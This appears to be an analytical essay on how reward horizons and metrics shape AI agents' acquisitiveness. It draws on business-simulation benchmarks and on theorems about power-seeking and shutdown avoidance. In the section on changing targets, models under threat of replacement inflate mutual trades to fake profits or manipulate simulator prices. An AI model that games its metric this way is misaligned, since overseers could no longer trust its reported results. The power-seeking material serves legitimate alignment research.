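With a discount factor γ below 1, the values in between no longer cancel out. If the first period's profit has full weight, the discounted total is

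γ^(T−1)·N_T − N₀ + (1 − γ)(N₁ + γN₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·N_{T−1})

The last group of terms rewards the agent for being wealthy before the final period. Suppose it starts with a net worth of 100 and has three periods. A cautious plan raises its net worth to 130 in the first period and keeps it there. An investment plan lowers it to 60, then raises it to 100 and finally to 140. Without discounting, the investment plan scores 40 and the cautious plan scores 30. With γ = 0.9, the investment plan scores 28.4 and the cautious plan still scores 30.

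A single reward for final net worth would favour the investment plan at either value of γ, because discounting multiplies both final values by the same number. A trainer who wants to give a reward in every period without changing that preference can use γN_t − N_{t−1} as the reward for period t. The discounted total is then γ^T·N_T − N₀.

How assets are valued matters most for an agent that counts only the immediate reward. If the reward is the change in cash, such an agent never restocks its shop, because stock costs money now and sells later. If the reward is the change in net worth and stock is valued at its purchase price, restocking doesn't reduce the reward, because the agent exchanges money for goods of the same recorded value.

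### What business simulations count at the end

Business simulations differ in how long they run and in what they count at the end. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run up to four online stores for a year. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single supermarket and tests models on it for 180 days. The table compares these two with CoffeeBench and the three simulations from the first section.

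| Simulation | Length of run | What the final score counts | Value of unsold stock that cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 2,000 messages | Cash and stock | 100 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One year | Money balance | 0 |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Cash | No stock, since the company sells software |
| CoffeeBench | 90 days | Net income | 100, or less if the market price is lower |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | Money in the bank and on the sales platform | 0 |
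| RetailBench | 180 days | Cash, stock and pending orders | 100 when new, falling to 0 over its shelf life |

A score's name does not reliably show what the score includes. The score that Fan and colleagues call total assets leaves out unsold stock. CoffeeBench scores agents on net income, but unsold stock affects the result almost as it does in Vending-Bench, because the cost of buying coffee reduces income only when the firm sells the coffee or the coffee loses value.

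None of the six scores counts the customers or reputation an agent has at the close. Under the break-even rule, an agent that maximises any of these scores should therefore stop spending on customers once the expected income before the close no longer covers the cost. It should also be willing to sacrifice goodwill for income in the last weeks.

CEO-Bench, a simulation built by Chen and colleagues, shows how far harvesting can go. Subscribers decide whether to stay when their monthly bill falls due, so after a subscriber's last bill before day 500, worse service can't cost the agent another payment from that person. The agent can then lower usage limits to save computing costs and show more advertisements. Research that can't raise income before day 500 only loses money. A company with no customers scores as well as a thriving one with the same cash, and two of the three best runs finished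 with no customers.

The scores also reward different treatment of leftover stock. Suppose a vending agent holds goods that cost 100 and can sell them for only 60 before the run ends. Selling them lowers the score that Backlund and Petersson use by 40, but raises the score that Epoch AI describes for Vending-Bench 2 by 60. An agent in the newer version should therefore order only what it can sell before the year ends, and then sell any remaining stock at whatever price it can get. In the original version, an order still in transit at the end would lower the score by its full price, because the score counts goods only once they are in storage or in the machine.

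E-Commerce Bench also gives the agent a reason to clear its stock. Unsold goods count for nothing, but an agent that closes a store can sell them for 10% of their purchase cost and stop paying a daily charge of 60 to 130 yuan. However, the score includes money from shipped orders that is still in escrow, where the platform holds it for nine days. Fan and colleagues describe an order of 40 items that cost 2,447 yuan and produced no spendable cash until day 16. If the score counted only money in the bank, an agent would have to place such an order at least 16 days before the end to get anything back, but because escrow counts, about a week would be enough. The platform pays refunds out of escrow when returned goods arrive, days after shipment, and the score doesn't subtract refunds still to come. The agent therefore has less reason in the last few days to avoid high prices or defective goods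 that lead to returns.

In CoffeeBench, a sale counts on delivery, even if the buyer has up to 90 days to pay. An agent can therefore sell more near the end by offering generous credit, as long as the buyer stays solvent. When the simulation ends, unsold coffee is valued at its cost or the recent market price, whichever is lower. Unsold gains don't count, so it's worth selling coffee at a profit before then. Buying coffee on the last day doesn't reduce profit unless the firm pays more than the market price, in which case it loses the difference.

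RetailBench reduces the value of stock in a straight line as it ages. A surplus that cost 100 and has a shelf life of 50 days loses 2 a day, so it is worth 80 after ten days. The agent gains by selling old goods at any price above this reduced value, even one below cost. It is less clear how last-minute orders are treated, because Zhang and colleagues include pending orders in their definition of final net worth but omit them from the formula in their appendix. An order placed on the last day keeps its value under the definition but loses its full price under the formula.

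### Changing the target but not the horizon

Most of these comparisons describe what an agent should do to maximise its score, which a real model may not do. Sugiura and colleagues provide some evidence of how real models behave by changing the target while keeping the length of the run at 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roasting firm, and one of four models ran the other. Sugiura and colleagues told both models that the board would replace them if they missed a target, which was either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income. They counted the runs in which the two firms sold goods to each other at inflated prices.

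| Target | Runs with inflated trades |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8 of 12 |
| Net income, without revaluing stock at the end | 6 of 12 |
| Net income, with stock revalued at the end | 1 of 12 |

In one run with the net-income target and no revaluation, each firm sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and kept the $12,000 kilogram it had bought as an asset. One firm later refused orders from retailers because roasting more coffee would have used up that kilogram first.

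Revaluing the stock made the trade unprofitable, because the simulator would have written the coffee down to its market price. Changing how the score valued stock therefore had more effect than changing the target from revenue to net income. With revaluation, two copies of GPT-6 Astra instead tried to influence the market price the simulator used.

This is limited evidence about acquisition. Each combination of model pair and target had only three runs, and the models were given their targets in a prompt instead of learning them from a reward. The other firm's model also mattered, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 took part in no inflated trades in its nine runs. The trades mostly raised reported results without adding much to what either firm owned. Still, they show that the choice of metric and the rules for valuing assets can change an agent's conduct while its horizon stays the same.

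### Is terminal value part of the metric?

The thesis counts terminal value as part of the horizon, but a critic could object that it is just as much a part of the metric. If an agent buys more after a trainer switches the reward from cash to net worth, one person can attribute the change to the metric and another to the horizon, even though both are describing the same reward.

The metric still matters because a credit equal to the purchase price can completely cancel the effect of the horizon. For a customer who costs c, the expected income over H periods without discounting is 240(1 − 0.95^H), and the expected loss of value is c(1 − 0.95^H). Buying is therefore profitable for any H whenever c is below 240.

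The objection becomes more serious if terminal value can include anything. Revenue equals cash profit plus all the money the agent has spent. Rewarding an agent on revenue is therefore equivalent to rewarding it on net worth with every purchase kept on the books permanently at full cost, even after the customers have left. A defender of the strong form could then describe revenue as cash profit with an unusual terminal value.

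Terminal value covers only what the agent still holds, so it can't include money spent on a customer who has left. Revenue and cash profit are therefore different metrics, even when the window, the discount factor and the terminal value of customers are the same. With one period left and no credit for customers, buying adds 12 to a revenue reward and subtracts 88 from a cash profit reward. A case like this would refute the strong form, at least for agents that respond to their rewards as the arithmetic predicts. A reward for the number of users on the last day is still hard to classify, because it consists entirely of credit for what the agent holds.

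The weak form is easier to defend. After one period, accounting profit still treats 95 of the 100 spent on a customer as an asset, which a defender can count as terminal value. This also explains why the highest price the agent would pay fell from 240 to 154 as the window grew from one period to 20. The share of the price still credited as an asset at the end of the window fell from 95% to nothing. The weak form is therefore consistent with these results, but it yields a prediction only when the terminal value stays fixed, and with ordinary accounts, changing the window usually changes the terminal value too.

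An experiment can avoid the dispute over labels by separately varying which income and costs count, how far ahead they count, and how much credit the agent gets for each asset at the end.

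## Do theorems about power-seeking show that patient agents acquire more?

The theorems show this only in part. Researchers have proved that, in certain environments, most possible goals are easier to achieve from a position with more options, and that very patient agents therefore tend to end up in such positions. Some of these results depend on patience, but others hold at any discount factor. The theorems also describe what is best for most goals in a large collection, whereas an agent rewarded on profit has one goal.

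The theorems formalise instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with many different final goals are therefore likely to pursue such means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves versions of this claim for agents that act optimally.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues describe an environment as a set of states, with fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number in every period it spends there. The POWER of a state (in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word) measures how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

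POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the best discounted return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an amount per period.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. An end state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. A hub that leads to a choice of three end states has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers, and neither figure depends on γ.

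For other positions, POWER does depend on γ. Suppose applying for a licence takes one extra period but then opens up nine end states. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accounts for such a delay by giving the average reward during the wait a weight of 1 − γ and the POWER of the next state a weight of γ. The average reward is 0.5 and the best of nine random rewards averages 0.9, so applying for the licence has a POWER of 0.5 + 0.4γ. This exceeds the hub's 0.75 only if γ is above 0.625.

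### The price of reaching a hub

A position can have more POWER and still not be worth moving to. Suppose an agent can settle in one end state immediately, or spend one period at a hub that gives no reward and then choose among three other end states. The agent knows the rewards of all four. If the immediate end state gives a reward of a in every period and the best one beyond the hub gives M, settling is worth a/(1 − γ) and going through the hub is worth γM/(1 − γ). Going through the hub is therefore better if γM is greater than a.

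For any given M, this has probability γM, because a is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Since M averages 0.75, the hub is optimal for a share 0.75γ of reward functions. This is a majority only if γ is above 2/3, which means an effective horizon of more than three periods. With no discounting and a window of H periods, the share is 0.75(H − 1)/H, which is a majority if H is at least 4.

| Discount factor γ | Share for which the hub is optimal if it pays nothing | Share if the hub also pays a random reward |
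|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.3% | 74.8% |

If the hub pays a random reward like the other states, the share is 0.5 + 0.25γ, which is a majority at any γ above 0. So the threshold of 2/3 comes from the income the agent gives up at the hub. Adding end states beyond the hub lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.55 with ten of them, and never to 0.5. A longer wait raises it much more. If the agent must go 12 periods without pay to reach the three end states, γ has to exceed about 0.967.

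### Keeping options open at no cost

One of the main theorems holds at every discount factor. Suppose action A leaves open a matching version of every future that action B allows, with the same timing, and perhaps others. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the states connect, A tends to be optimal at least as often as B. Here "tends to" means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions make A optimal as make B optimal.

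This theorem does not support the horizon thesis, because it applies to impatient agents as well as patient ones. It describes a situation like one in which a wholesaler gives the agent an exclusive contract for free, and the agent keeps all its earlier options and gains some new ones. The theorem does not cover the unpaid hub, because the agent loses a period there and no future beyond the hub has the same timing as settling immediately.

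Another theorem does depend on patience, because it covers agents that maximise their average reward per period over an endless future. If one set of end states contains a matching version of another, and the two sets meet some technical conditions, such agents tend to end up in the larger set. In the hub example, 75% of reward functions favour the three end states over the single one. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves the agent in a single "game over" state, while staying alive gives it access to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown.

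The one-off cost of an acquisition doesn't affect an agent's average reward over an endless future, because it is spread over infinitely many periods. Suppose settling pays 0.5 a period, the best end state beyond the hub pays 0.75, and entering the hub costs a fee of 10. A discounting agent should pay the fee only if γ is above about 0.977. If the fee is 100, γ must be above about 0.9975. An agent that maximises its average reward should pay the fee in both cases, and should pay even a fee of a billion.

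Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. This conjecture is very close to the horizon thesis.

### How the results change with the discount factor

Turner's dissertation covers intermediate discount factors in more detail. At γ = 0, if every action has a deterministic outcome and rewards are independent and identically distributed, all actions are equally likely to be optimal, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to seek power. This result gives the 50% in the table's last column. The figure for the unpaid hub is 0% because its reward is always the lowest possible. Advertising is more like the unpaid hub, since it costs money before it brings any in.

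Turner also shows that, when outcomes are certain, changing γ can change the best action only where the agent could face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If no such choice is possible, and every available future is the single best for some reward function and discount factor, no action is more likely than another to be optimal. He conjectures that the second condition is unnecessary. If he is right, instrumental convergence in these environments exists only where changing γ can change the best action.

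Patience doesn't matter for every goal. If outcomes are certain and only one state gives any reward, the agent should take the shortest route to that state at any γ above 0. An agent rewarded only for holding a monopoly would therefore try to get one as fast as possible, even with a very low discount factor. In this case the metric makes the agent acquisitive and the discount factor has no effect.

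A higher γ also does not always strengthen a tendency. Turner describes a small environment in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal if all rewards from 0 to 1 are equally common. If high rewards are more common than low ones, the probability that one of the actions is optimal becomes (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. This probability rises from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.5375 at γ = 0.5, then falls back to 0.5 at γ = 1.

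When γ is close enough to 1, the ranking of states by POWER stops changing. But at any γ below 1, the optimal choice under some reward functions still differs from the long-run choice. Suppose settling gives a reward of 0.995, and the best end state gives 1 but can only be reached through a hub that gives no reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 settles, and it would use the hub only if γ were above 0.995.

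Patience can also make it less important to hold a position now, if the agent can easily reach it later. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. By this measure, a very patient agent gains almost nothing by filling its warehouse today if it can always do so tomorrow. It could gain much more by securing an exclusive contract that a rival might otherwise take permanently. A longer horizon may therefore change what an agent acquires as well as how much.

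### Power in a maze

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER at different discount factors in *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems*. He used gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between the squares of a grid or stays where it is. On a three-by-three grid, the centre is at most two steps from any other square, while a corner is four steps from the opposite corner. As expected, the centre has more POWER than the corners.

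In a maze, a short-sighted agent has roughly the same POWER at every junction, less in corridors and least at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is concentrated in a few squares near the centre. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the agent may need at least ten steps to reach the best square, and from the other it never needs more than seven. This difference hardly matters to the short-sighted agent but matters a great deal to the far-sighted one. Harris varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99 in the maze, and he found the same contrast on an irregular grid of 220 squares.

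He also reports that POWER always rises as the horizon lengthens. This is true on his grids because the agent can always stay on a good square once it gets there, but it isn't true in every environment. In an example by Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in one state but can visit a neighbouring state only every other period. The POWER of the first state falls from about 0.67 to 0.58 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

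These calculations show which positions are valuable on average, but they don't show an agent giving anything up to reach one. Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for the few central squares, though he warns that experiments with a single agent cannot settle this. In a reply to a reader, he describes a later experiment with two agents, where being able to trap the other agent in a dead-end corridor became valuable only once the agents were far-sighted enough. To trap the other, an agent had to stand at the corridor's entrance, which limited its own movement. Keeping its own options open was worth more in that case, but being able to trap the other agent still had value.

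### From many goals to one

Most reward functions may favour a hub even though the agent's actual reward function does not. Suppose an agent can keep its present shop, or spend a period without income building a warehouse and then choose among three new lines of business. The four options pay 10, 6, 3 and 1 a period, but these amounts can be assigned to them in different ways.

| Present shop pays | Best new business pays | When building the warehouse is worthwhile |
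|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Never |
| 6 | 10 | γ above 0.6 |
| 3 | 10 | γ above 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | γ above 0.1 |

If γ is above 0.6, three of the four cases favour the warehouse, which is the kind of majority the theorems describe. But an agent rewarded on profit faces only one of these cases, determined by its market. If the present shop pays 10, no amount of patience makes the warehouse worth building. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Their counts treat all the ways of reassigning rewards equally, but designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random.

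An agent that knows its goal may also have no use for extra options. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three end states and a more direct route leads to only two of them. For a very patient agent with random rewards, the longer route has more POWER (0.75 compared with 0.67). But it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those for which the best end state is the one the direct route can't reach. For the rest, the direct route reaches the best end state sooner.

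The averages become more relevant if the agent doesn't yet know which business will be most profitable. Suppose it knows only that each option could pay anything from 0 to 1 a period, and that it will learn what the three new businesses pay once it has built the warehouse. The expected value of keeping the present shop is 0.5/(1 − γ), and that of building the warehouse is 0.75γ/(1 − γ). The agent should therefore build if γ is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. Here the average is taken over the markets one agent might face instead of the goals many agents might have. This result holds only if the agent can learn what the new businesses pay before it chooses one. If it had to pick one at random, the warehouse would be worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), which is always less than the value of keeping the shop.

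An agent rewarded on cash profit or net worth has a direct reason to gain money, so the theorems are hardly needed to explain why it would. They are more informative about leverage or staying in operation, which are not rewarded directly.

### Agents that have learned from training

The theorems so far assume that the agent acts optimally, but trained agents rarely do. Turner and colleagues show how this can change which position is better. In their example, one position leads easily to two end states. Another leads to three, but reaching two of them requires picking the single correct action out of an astronomically large number. The second position formally has more POWER, but an agent that is still learning can do more from the first. Similarly, an agent that can't run a company gains little power by buying it.

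Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They study "retargetable" decision-making, in which changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the choice towards different outcomes. If four settings each lead to a different outcome, and three of those outcomes lie beyond a hub, then three of the settings send the agent through the hub. They prove that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, and they apply the result to learned behaviour in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. But the result is about most settings, so it may not hold for the particular one a company chooses when it trains an agent for profit.

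Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the range of goals to those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of these. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

This is a better model of an agent trained on profit, because the trainer knows the rewards but can't be sure what goal the agent has learned. An agent that pursues profit over the next 90 days and one that pursues profit with no time limit could earn identical rewards throughout training, yet act differently afterwards. However, the proof concerns a choice about shutdown. It doesn't show that an agent would pay for customers or equipment, or how its willingness to pay would change with the horizon of its training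 reward.

### When "more power" has no clear meaning

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney accepts that the claim that power is instrumentally convergent has some truth, but argues that it may not help much in predicting what agents will do. In many situations, no suitable definition of power ranks the available options. For example, an agent might choose between $50,000 in cash and an exclusive contract with a wholesaler. The contract may block rivals in a way that the cash could not, but the cash can pay for things that the contract can't, so knowing that the agent tends to seek power doesn't reveal which it will take.

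Each option's POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. The contract has more POWER if they mostly reward control over the local market, while the cash has more if they reward many unrelated purchases. Tarsney also objects that results based on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of both.

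He expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled the whole market could do almost anything that either the cash or the contract would allow. Most business decisions offer far less power, so the argument applies better to a possible takeover of an industry than to the purchase of a second vending machine.

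### Strong form, weak form

The theorems do not support the strong form of the horizon thesis. In the example with the unpaid hub, 67.5% of reward functions favour the hub at γ = 0.9 and the rest do not. All these agents have the same horizon, so only their reward functions can explain the difference. A defender of the thesis could reasonably reply that revenue and cash profit are much more alike than two random reward functions, but then the theorems can't show how much the choice between business metrics matters.

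The weak form has some support. If an agent must give something up to gain more options, a higher γ can make the sacrifice worthwhile for more reward functions, as it does in the hub example. No general theorem shows that the share of such reward functions always rises with γ, and the claim about accumulating resources remains a conjecture. For a particular profit-rewarded agent, the break-even rule gives a more precise prediction.

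## What happens when only the horizon is changed?

An experimenter could test whether the horizon makes an agent acquire more by running the same agent twice in the same business, with the same metric, and changing only how far ahead its results count. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they shortened CEO-Bench, their simulated software start-up, from 500 days to 50. Most models still failed to make a profit. This is weak evidence about acquisition because the comparison covers what the agents earned, not what they spent on growth.

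### How spending turns into revenue

The start-up finds customers mainly through advertising. The simulator has 26 groups of customers, and each responds differently to each advertising channel. For each group, the expected number of new prospects in a day is

reputation × room left in the market × outside conditions × (advertising spend × the channel's yield + referrals from existing customers)

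"Outside conditions" combines four multipliers, for the season, the economy, reactions to the company's social media posts and temporary surges in demand. The agent can't see a channel's yield and has to infer it from past sales. A prospect subscribes only if the product is good enough for the price.

Referrals make customers worth more to a patient agent. The customer from the earlier sections costs 100, brings in 12 a period and stays with probability 0.95. Suppose each customer also refers an average of 0.02 new customers per period at no cost, and the new customers do the same.

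| Periods left | Value without referrals | Value with referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| 11 | 103.5 | 113.9 |
| No end date | 240 | 400 |

Referrals add 2% to the customer's value over three periods and 67% with no end date. They shorten the break-even window only from 11 periods to 10, so they would hardly affect what an agent with a short horizon does.

The benefits of spending on product quality don't last as long, because competitors catch up. Each time they respond to the company's general improvements, they raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the accumulated gain. At the average of 35%, three responses would leave about 27% of the original advantage. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. A long horizon therefore favours some kinds of spending in CEO-Bench much more than others.

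Income can lag far behind spending. In its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started with $1 million and had about $626,000 left by day 30, after paying for advertising, development, computing capacity and operations. It finished with $12.6 million. If the run had ended on day 30, the company would have lost more than a third of its money under the same plan.

### Cutting the run to 50 days

In the horizon test, Chen and colleagues told the agents to maximise their cash balance over 50 days. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with a profit. The researchers concluded that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

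The horizon thesis predicts instead that agents with 50 days will spend less on growth than agents with 500. Checking this requires knowing how much the agents spent on advertising, development and research in runs of each length. Chen and colleagues don't report this spending for the 50-day runs, so the test does not measure acquisitiveness.

The spending can't be inferred from the losses either. Customers pay monthly, and Chen and colleagues' estimate of the most cash an agent could earn in 500 days assumes 16 billing dates, from day 30 to day 480. Only one of those dates falls within a 50-day run. In the simulation, customers have different billing days, but few could pay more than once or twice in 50 days. Much of the spending that makes sense over 500 days would therefore lose money over 50.

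For example, the best version of the simple rule-based program that outscored every model spends $6,200 a day on development, $750 a day on advertising from day 20 and at least $100 a day on operations. Over 50 days that comes to about $338,000, not counting capacity and computing costs. The program would need about 13,500 payments of $25, the price of its middle plan, to recover the money in time.

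A model that finished a 50-day run with $990,000 might have sensibly decided to buy almost nothing, while one that finished with $600,000 might have followed a growth plan suited to a much longer run. Both made a loss, but only the first would have behaved as the horizon thesis predicts. It would help to know how an idle company would have done, since the company pays a fixed charge for capacity even without customers, but Chen and colleagues don't report this.

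The company starts with no customers, so GPT-5.5 must have gained some to make a profit. This shows that acquiring some customers could pay off within 50 days. A short horizon may have reduced the model's spending on growth, but it did not stop the model from acquiring customers.

### Differences between runs of the same length

Even with spending figures, a few runs might not be enough to detect the effect of the horizon, because results for the same model vary widely even when the horizon stays at 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports CEO-Bench results that differ greatly from those Chen and colleagues published later.

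| Best 500-day run | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

The program's score is the same in both sets, so the parts of the simulated market it used had probably not changed. The models' scores fell by between 73% and more than 99%. Some of the earlier runs were irregular. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 refused to continue in one of them, and that Opus 4.8 handled some of Fable 5's requests in the other two.

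GPT-5.5 was therefore one of the strongest models over 500 days in the earlier results but lost nearly all its money in the later ones. Its success over 50 days could be evidence of general business skill if compared with the earlier results, or of a particular talent for short runs if compared with the later ones.

Runs within the later set differ just as much. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

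Shortening the run also changes how much the model has to remember. At the start of each simulated week, the software that connects the model to the simulator clears the record of the model's past actions, keeping only its instructions and a memory file it can edit. This happens about 71 times in a 500-day run and about seven times in a 50-day run. A model with poor notes could lose track of a long-term plan even if it had an incentive to follow it. The longer run would then show less investment for reasons unrelated to the scoring horizon.

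### What profit leaves out

An experimenter who recorded only advertising would miss most of the start-up's investment. Advertising makes up 11% of the rule-based program's daily spending on advertising and development. In Chen and colleagues' estimate of the most cash an agent could earn, advertising and charges for new leads come to about $116 million out of $2.16 billion in costs, while development aimed at particular groups costs $424 million. Most of the rest goes to computing, mainly to serve existing customers. A measure of acquisition would have to include development and research but leave out most of the computing bill.

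Profit is a poor substitute for such a measure, because a longer horizon can raise profit without any acquisition. Suppose two companies sell the same product. If both keep their prices high, each earns 10 a period. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 in that period, but the other then cuts its price too and each earns 4 from then on. With no end date, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ). The first is at least as good as the second if

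γ ≥ 8/14 ≈ 0.571

Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 could therefore increase each company's profit from 4 to 10 a period. Both companies would have gained market power, meaning they could charge customers more than they could under competition. A patient seller passes up 8 today for higher income later, much as an investor would, but it has bought nothing it could keep, sell or use against its rival. The rival can also end the arrangement at any time by cutting its price.

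The result also depends on whether the horizon has a known end. If both companies know which period is the last, neither has anything to lose by undercutting the other then. Because each can expect this, neither has a reason to keep prices high in the period before or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier period. A long window with a known end can therefore lead to low prices where a high discount factor would support high ones, although the companies acquire nothing in either case.

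### What the agents did as the end approached

The horizon also changes within a single 500-day run, because the time left shrinks each day while the metric stays the same. An agent that responds to this should at some point stop investing and start taking profit from what it has built. This response is hard to isolate because the company and its market change too, so an agent may lose its customers without having planned to.

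The three models that made a profit in their best runs finished in very different ways.

| | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Customers in best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 | Kept a smaller base into the final week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 | Fell gradually to zero by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 | Fell to zero around the middle of the run |

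Fable 5 provides the clearest evidence of a planned harvest. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast the company's cash to the end of the run, with an operations budget of $35,000 for the first of the five remaining weeks, $28,000 for each of the next two, $14,000 for the fourth and $7,000 for the last. Operations spending helps keep customers by funding support and reducing outages, so the break-even rule predicts that this budget will shrink near the end.

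The program also matched product quality to the billing dates. The company can serve customers with a better or a cheaper AI model, and Fable 5 planned to use the cheaper one only in the week, out of five, when the fewest bills fell due. Only 325 customers would be billed that week, and the forecast assumed that 92% of them, about 300, would leave. Based on the prices in the program, the switch would have cut the week's computing bill from about $222,000 to about $89,000 and lost roughly $39,000 in payments. Fable 5 planned to return to the better model the following week, when 2,300 customers were due to pay. This is deliberate harvesting, since the plan gave up customers to save money now.

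The gains were small relative to the company's wealth. Reducing the operations budget saved $63,000, or about 0.5% of final cash, compared with spending $35,000 every week. In the forecast that Fable 5 treated as most likely, the company's balance rose by only about $16,000 over the five weeks, even though the company started with 7,061 customers. In the first week of that forecast, it would collect about $290,000 in payments and keep about $8,500 after costs. The actual final balance was between this forecast and a more optimistic one, which suggests that the last weeks went roughly as expected but doesn't show that Fable 5 followed its budget exactly.

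GPT-5.6 Sol's case is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues write that it gradually wound down its customer base, which sounds deliberate, and it finished with almost as much cash as Fable 5. But a planned liquidation would normally keep profitable customers until their last bill, in the final 30 days. Sol had lost its customers by day 420, when each could still have paid at least twice. It may have failed to keep them, or it may have decided that they cost more to serve than they paid. Fable 5's thin margins make a deliberate decision plausible, although the two models served different groups of customers. If Sol's margins were similar, losing the customers 80 days early would have cost it very little.

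Opus 4.8 turned to harvesting much earlier. Chen and colleagues say it explored widely at first and became passive once it had built up a cash reserve. On day 231, it analysed about 16,000 customers whose bills were due that week. About 85% had cancelled, and the losses varied greatly between groups.

| Customers billed that week | Number | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Early customers on plan A | 3,301 | 71% |
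| Early customers on plan B | 680 | 3% |
| Later customers on plan A | 10,613 | 100% |
| Later customers on plan B | 1,405 | 48% |

"Early" here means customers who had joined by day 70. Losing so many of them at once looks more like a failure to retain customers than an orderly liquidation, particularly as Opus 4.8 was still trying to predict who would stay. Some of the cancellations may still have resulted from a choice, such as spending less on quality, that Opus 4.8 expected to pay off.

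The end of the run is an unlikely reason for that choice. With 269 days left, a customer could still have paid eight or nine more bills. In the reinvestment model described earlier, an agent that doesn't discount should stop investing that early only if a reinvested dollar takes about 269 days to earn back. In its best run, Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy and ended up with five times as much money. Opus 4.8 may instead have misjudged the returns on further investment, or competitors may have made its customers too expensive to keep.

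The rule-based program had no plan for the end. It spent the same amounts on development and advertising each day as long as its cash stayed above a set floor, and still finished ahead of every model. Stopping both kinds of spending for the last 30 days would have saved it $208,500, about 1.3% of its final balance, assuming no customers left as a result. In CEO-Bench, cutting spending at the right time before the end matters far less than building a profitable business. An agent with a poor sense of its horizon could therefore score very well, so final cash is a weak test of whether an agent took the end date into account.

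### Other ways to vary the horizon

Some researchers have varied the discount factor while keeping the task's reward the same. Ma and colleagues did this for tasks in everyday apps, and Liu and colleagues did it for a guessing game, but neither setting gives an agent much to acquire. Two business simulations contain investments that pay off late, so they would suit a horizon experiment.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up that takes on contracts for clients. Each model began with $200,000 and tried to finish the year with as much money as possible. Completing a client's tasks raises that client's trust and slightly lowers every other client's. Higher trust reduces the work needed on that client's later tasks by up to half and unlocks better-paid ones. The strongest models concentrated on one or two clients early on, and their results began to pull ahead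 of the others' after about 60 days. A 60-day version of the test could therefore miss much of the benefit of building trust.

All the runs in that study lasted one year, but the YC-Bench documentation describes a simulated period of one to three years. An experimenter could compare these lengths and measure how much each model concentrated on a few clients in the first months. If the horizon matters, models given a three-year horizon should more often turn down a well-paid job from a new client to build trust with an existing one.

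A longer run could discourage some kinds of growth, though. Each completed task permanently raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. Suppose a task pays $10,000 and adds $500 a month to the payroll. With 12 months left, the raises cost $6,000 and the agent gains $4,000. With 36 months left, they cost $18,000 and the agent loses $8,000, unless the task brings enough trust or skill to make up the difference. As with the advertising bought on credit, an agent with a short horizon could therefore take on more work than one with a long horizon.

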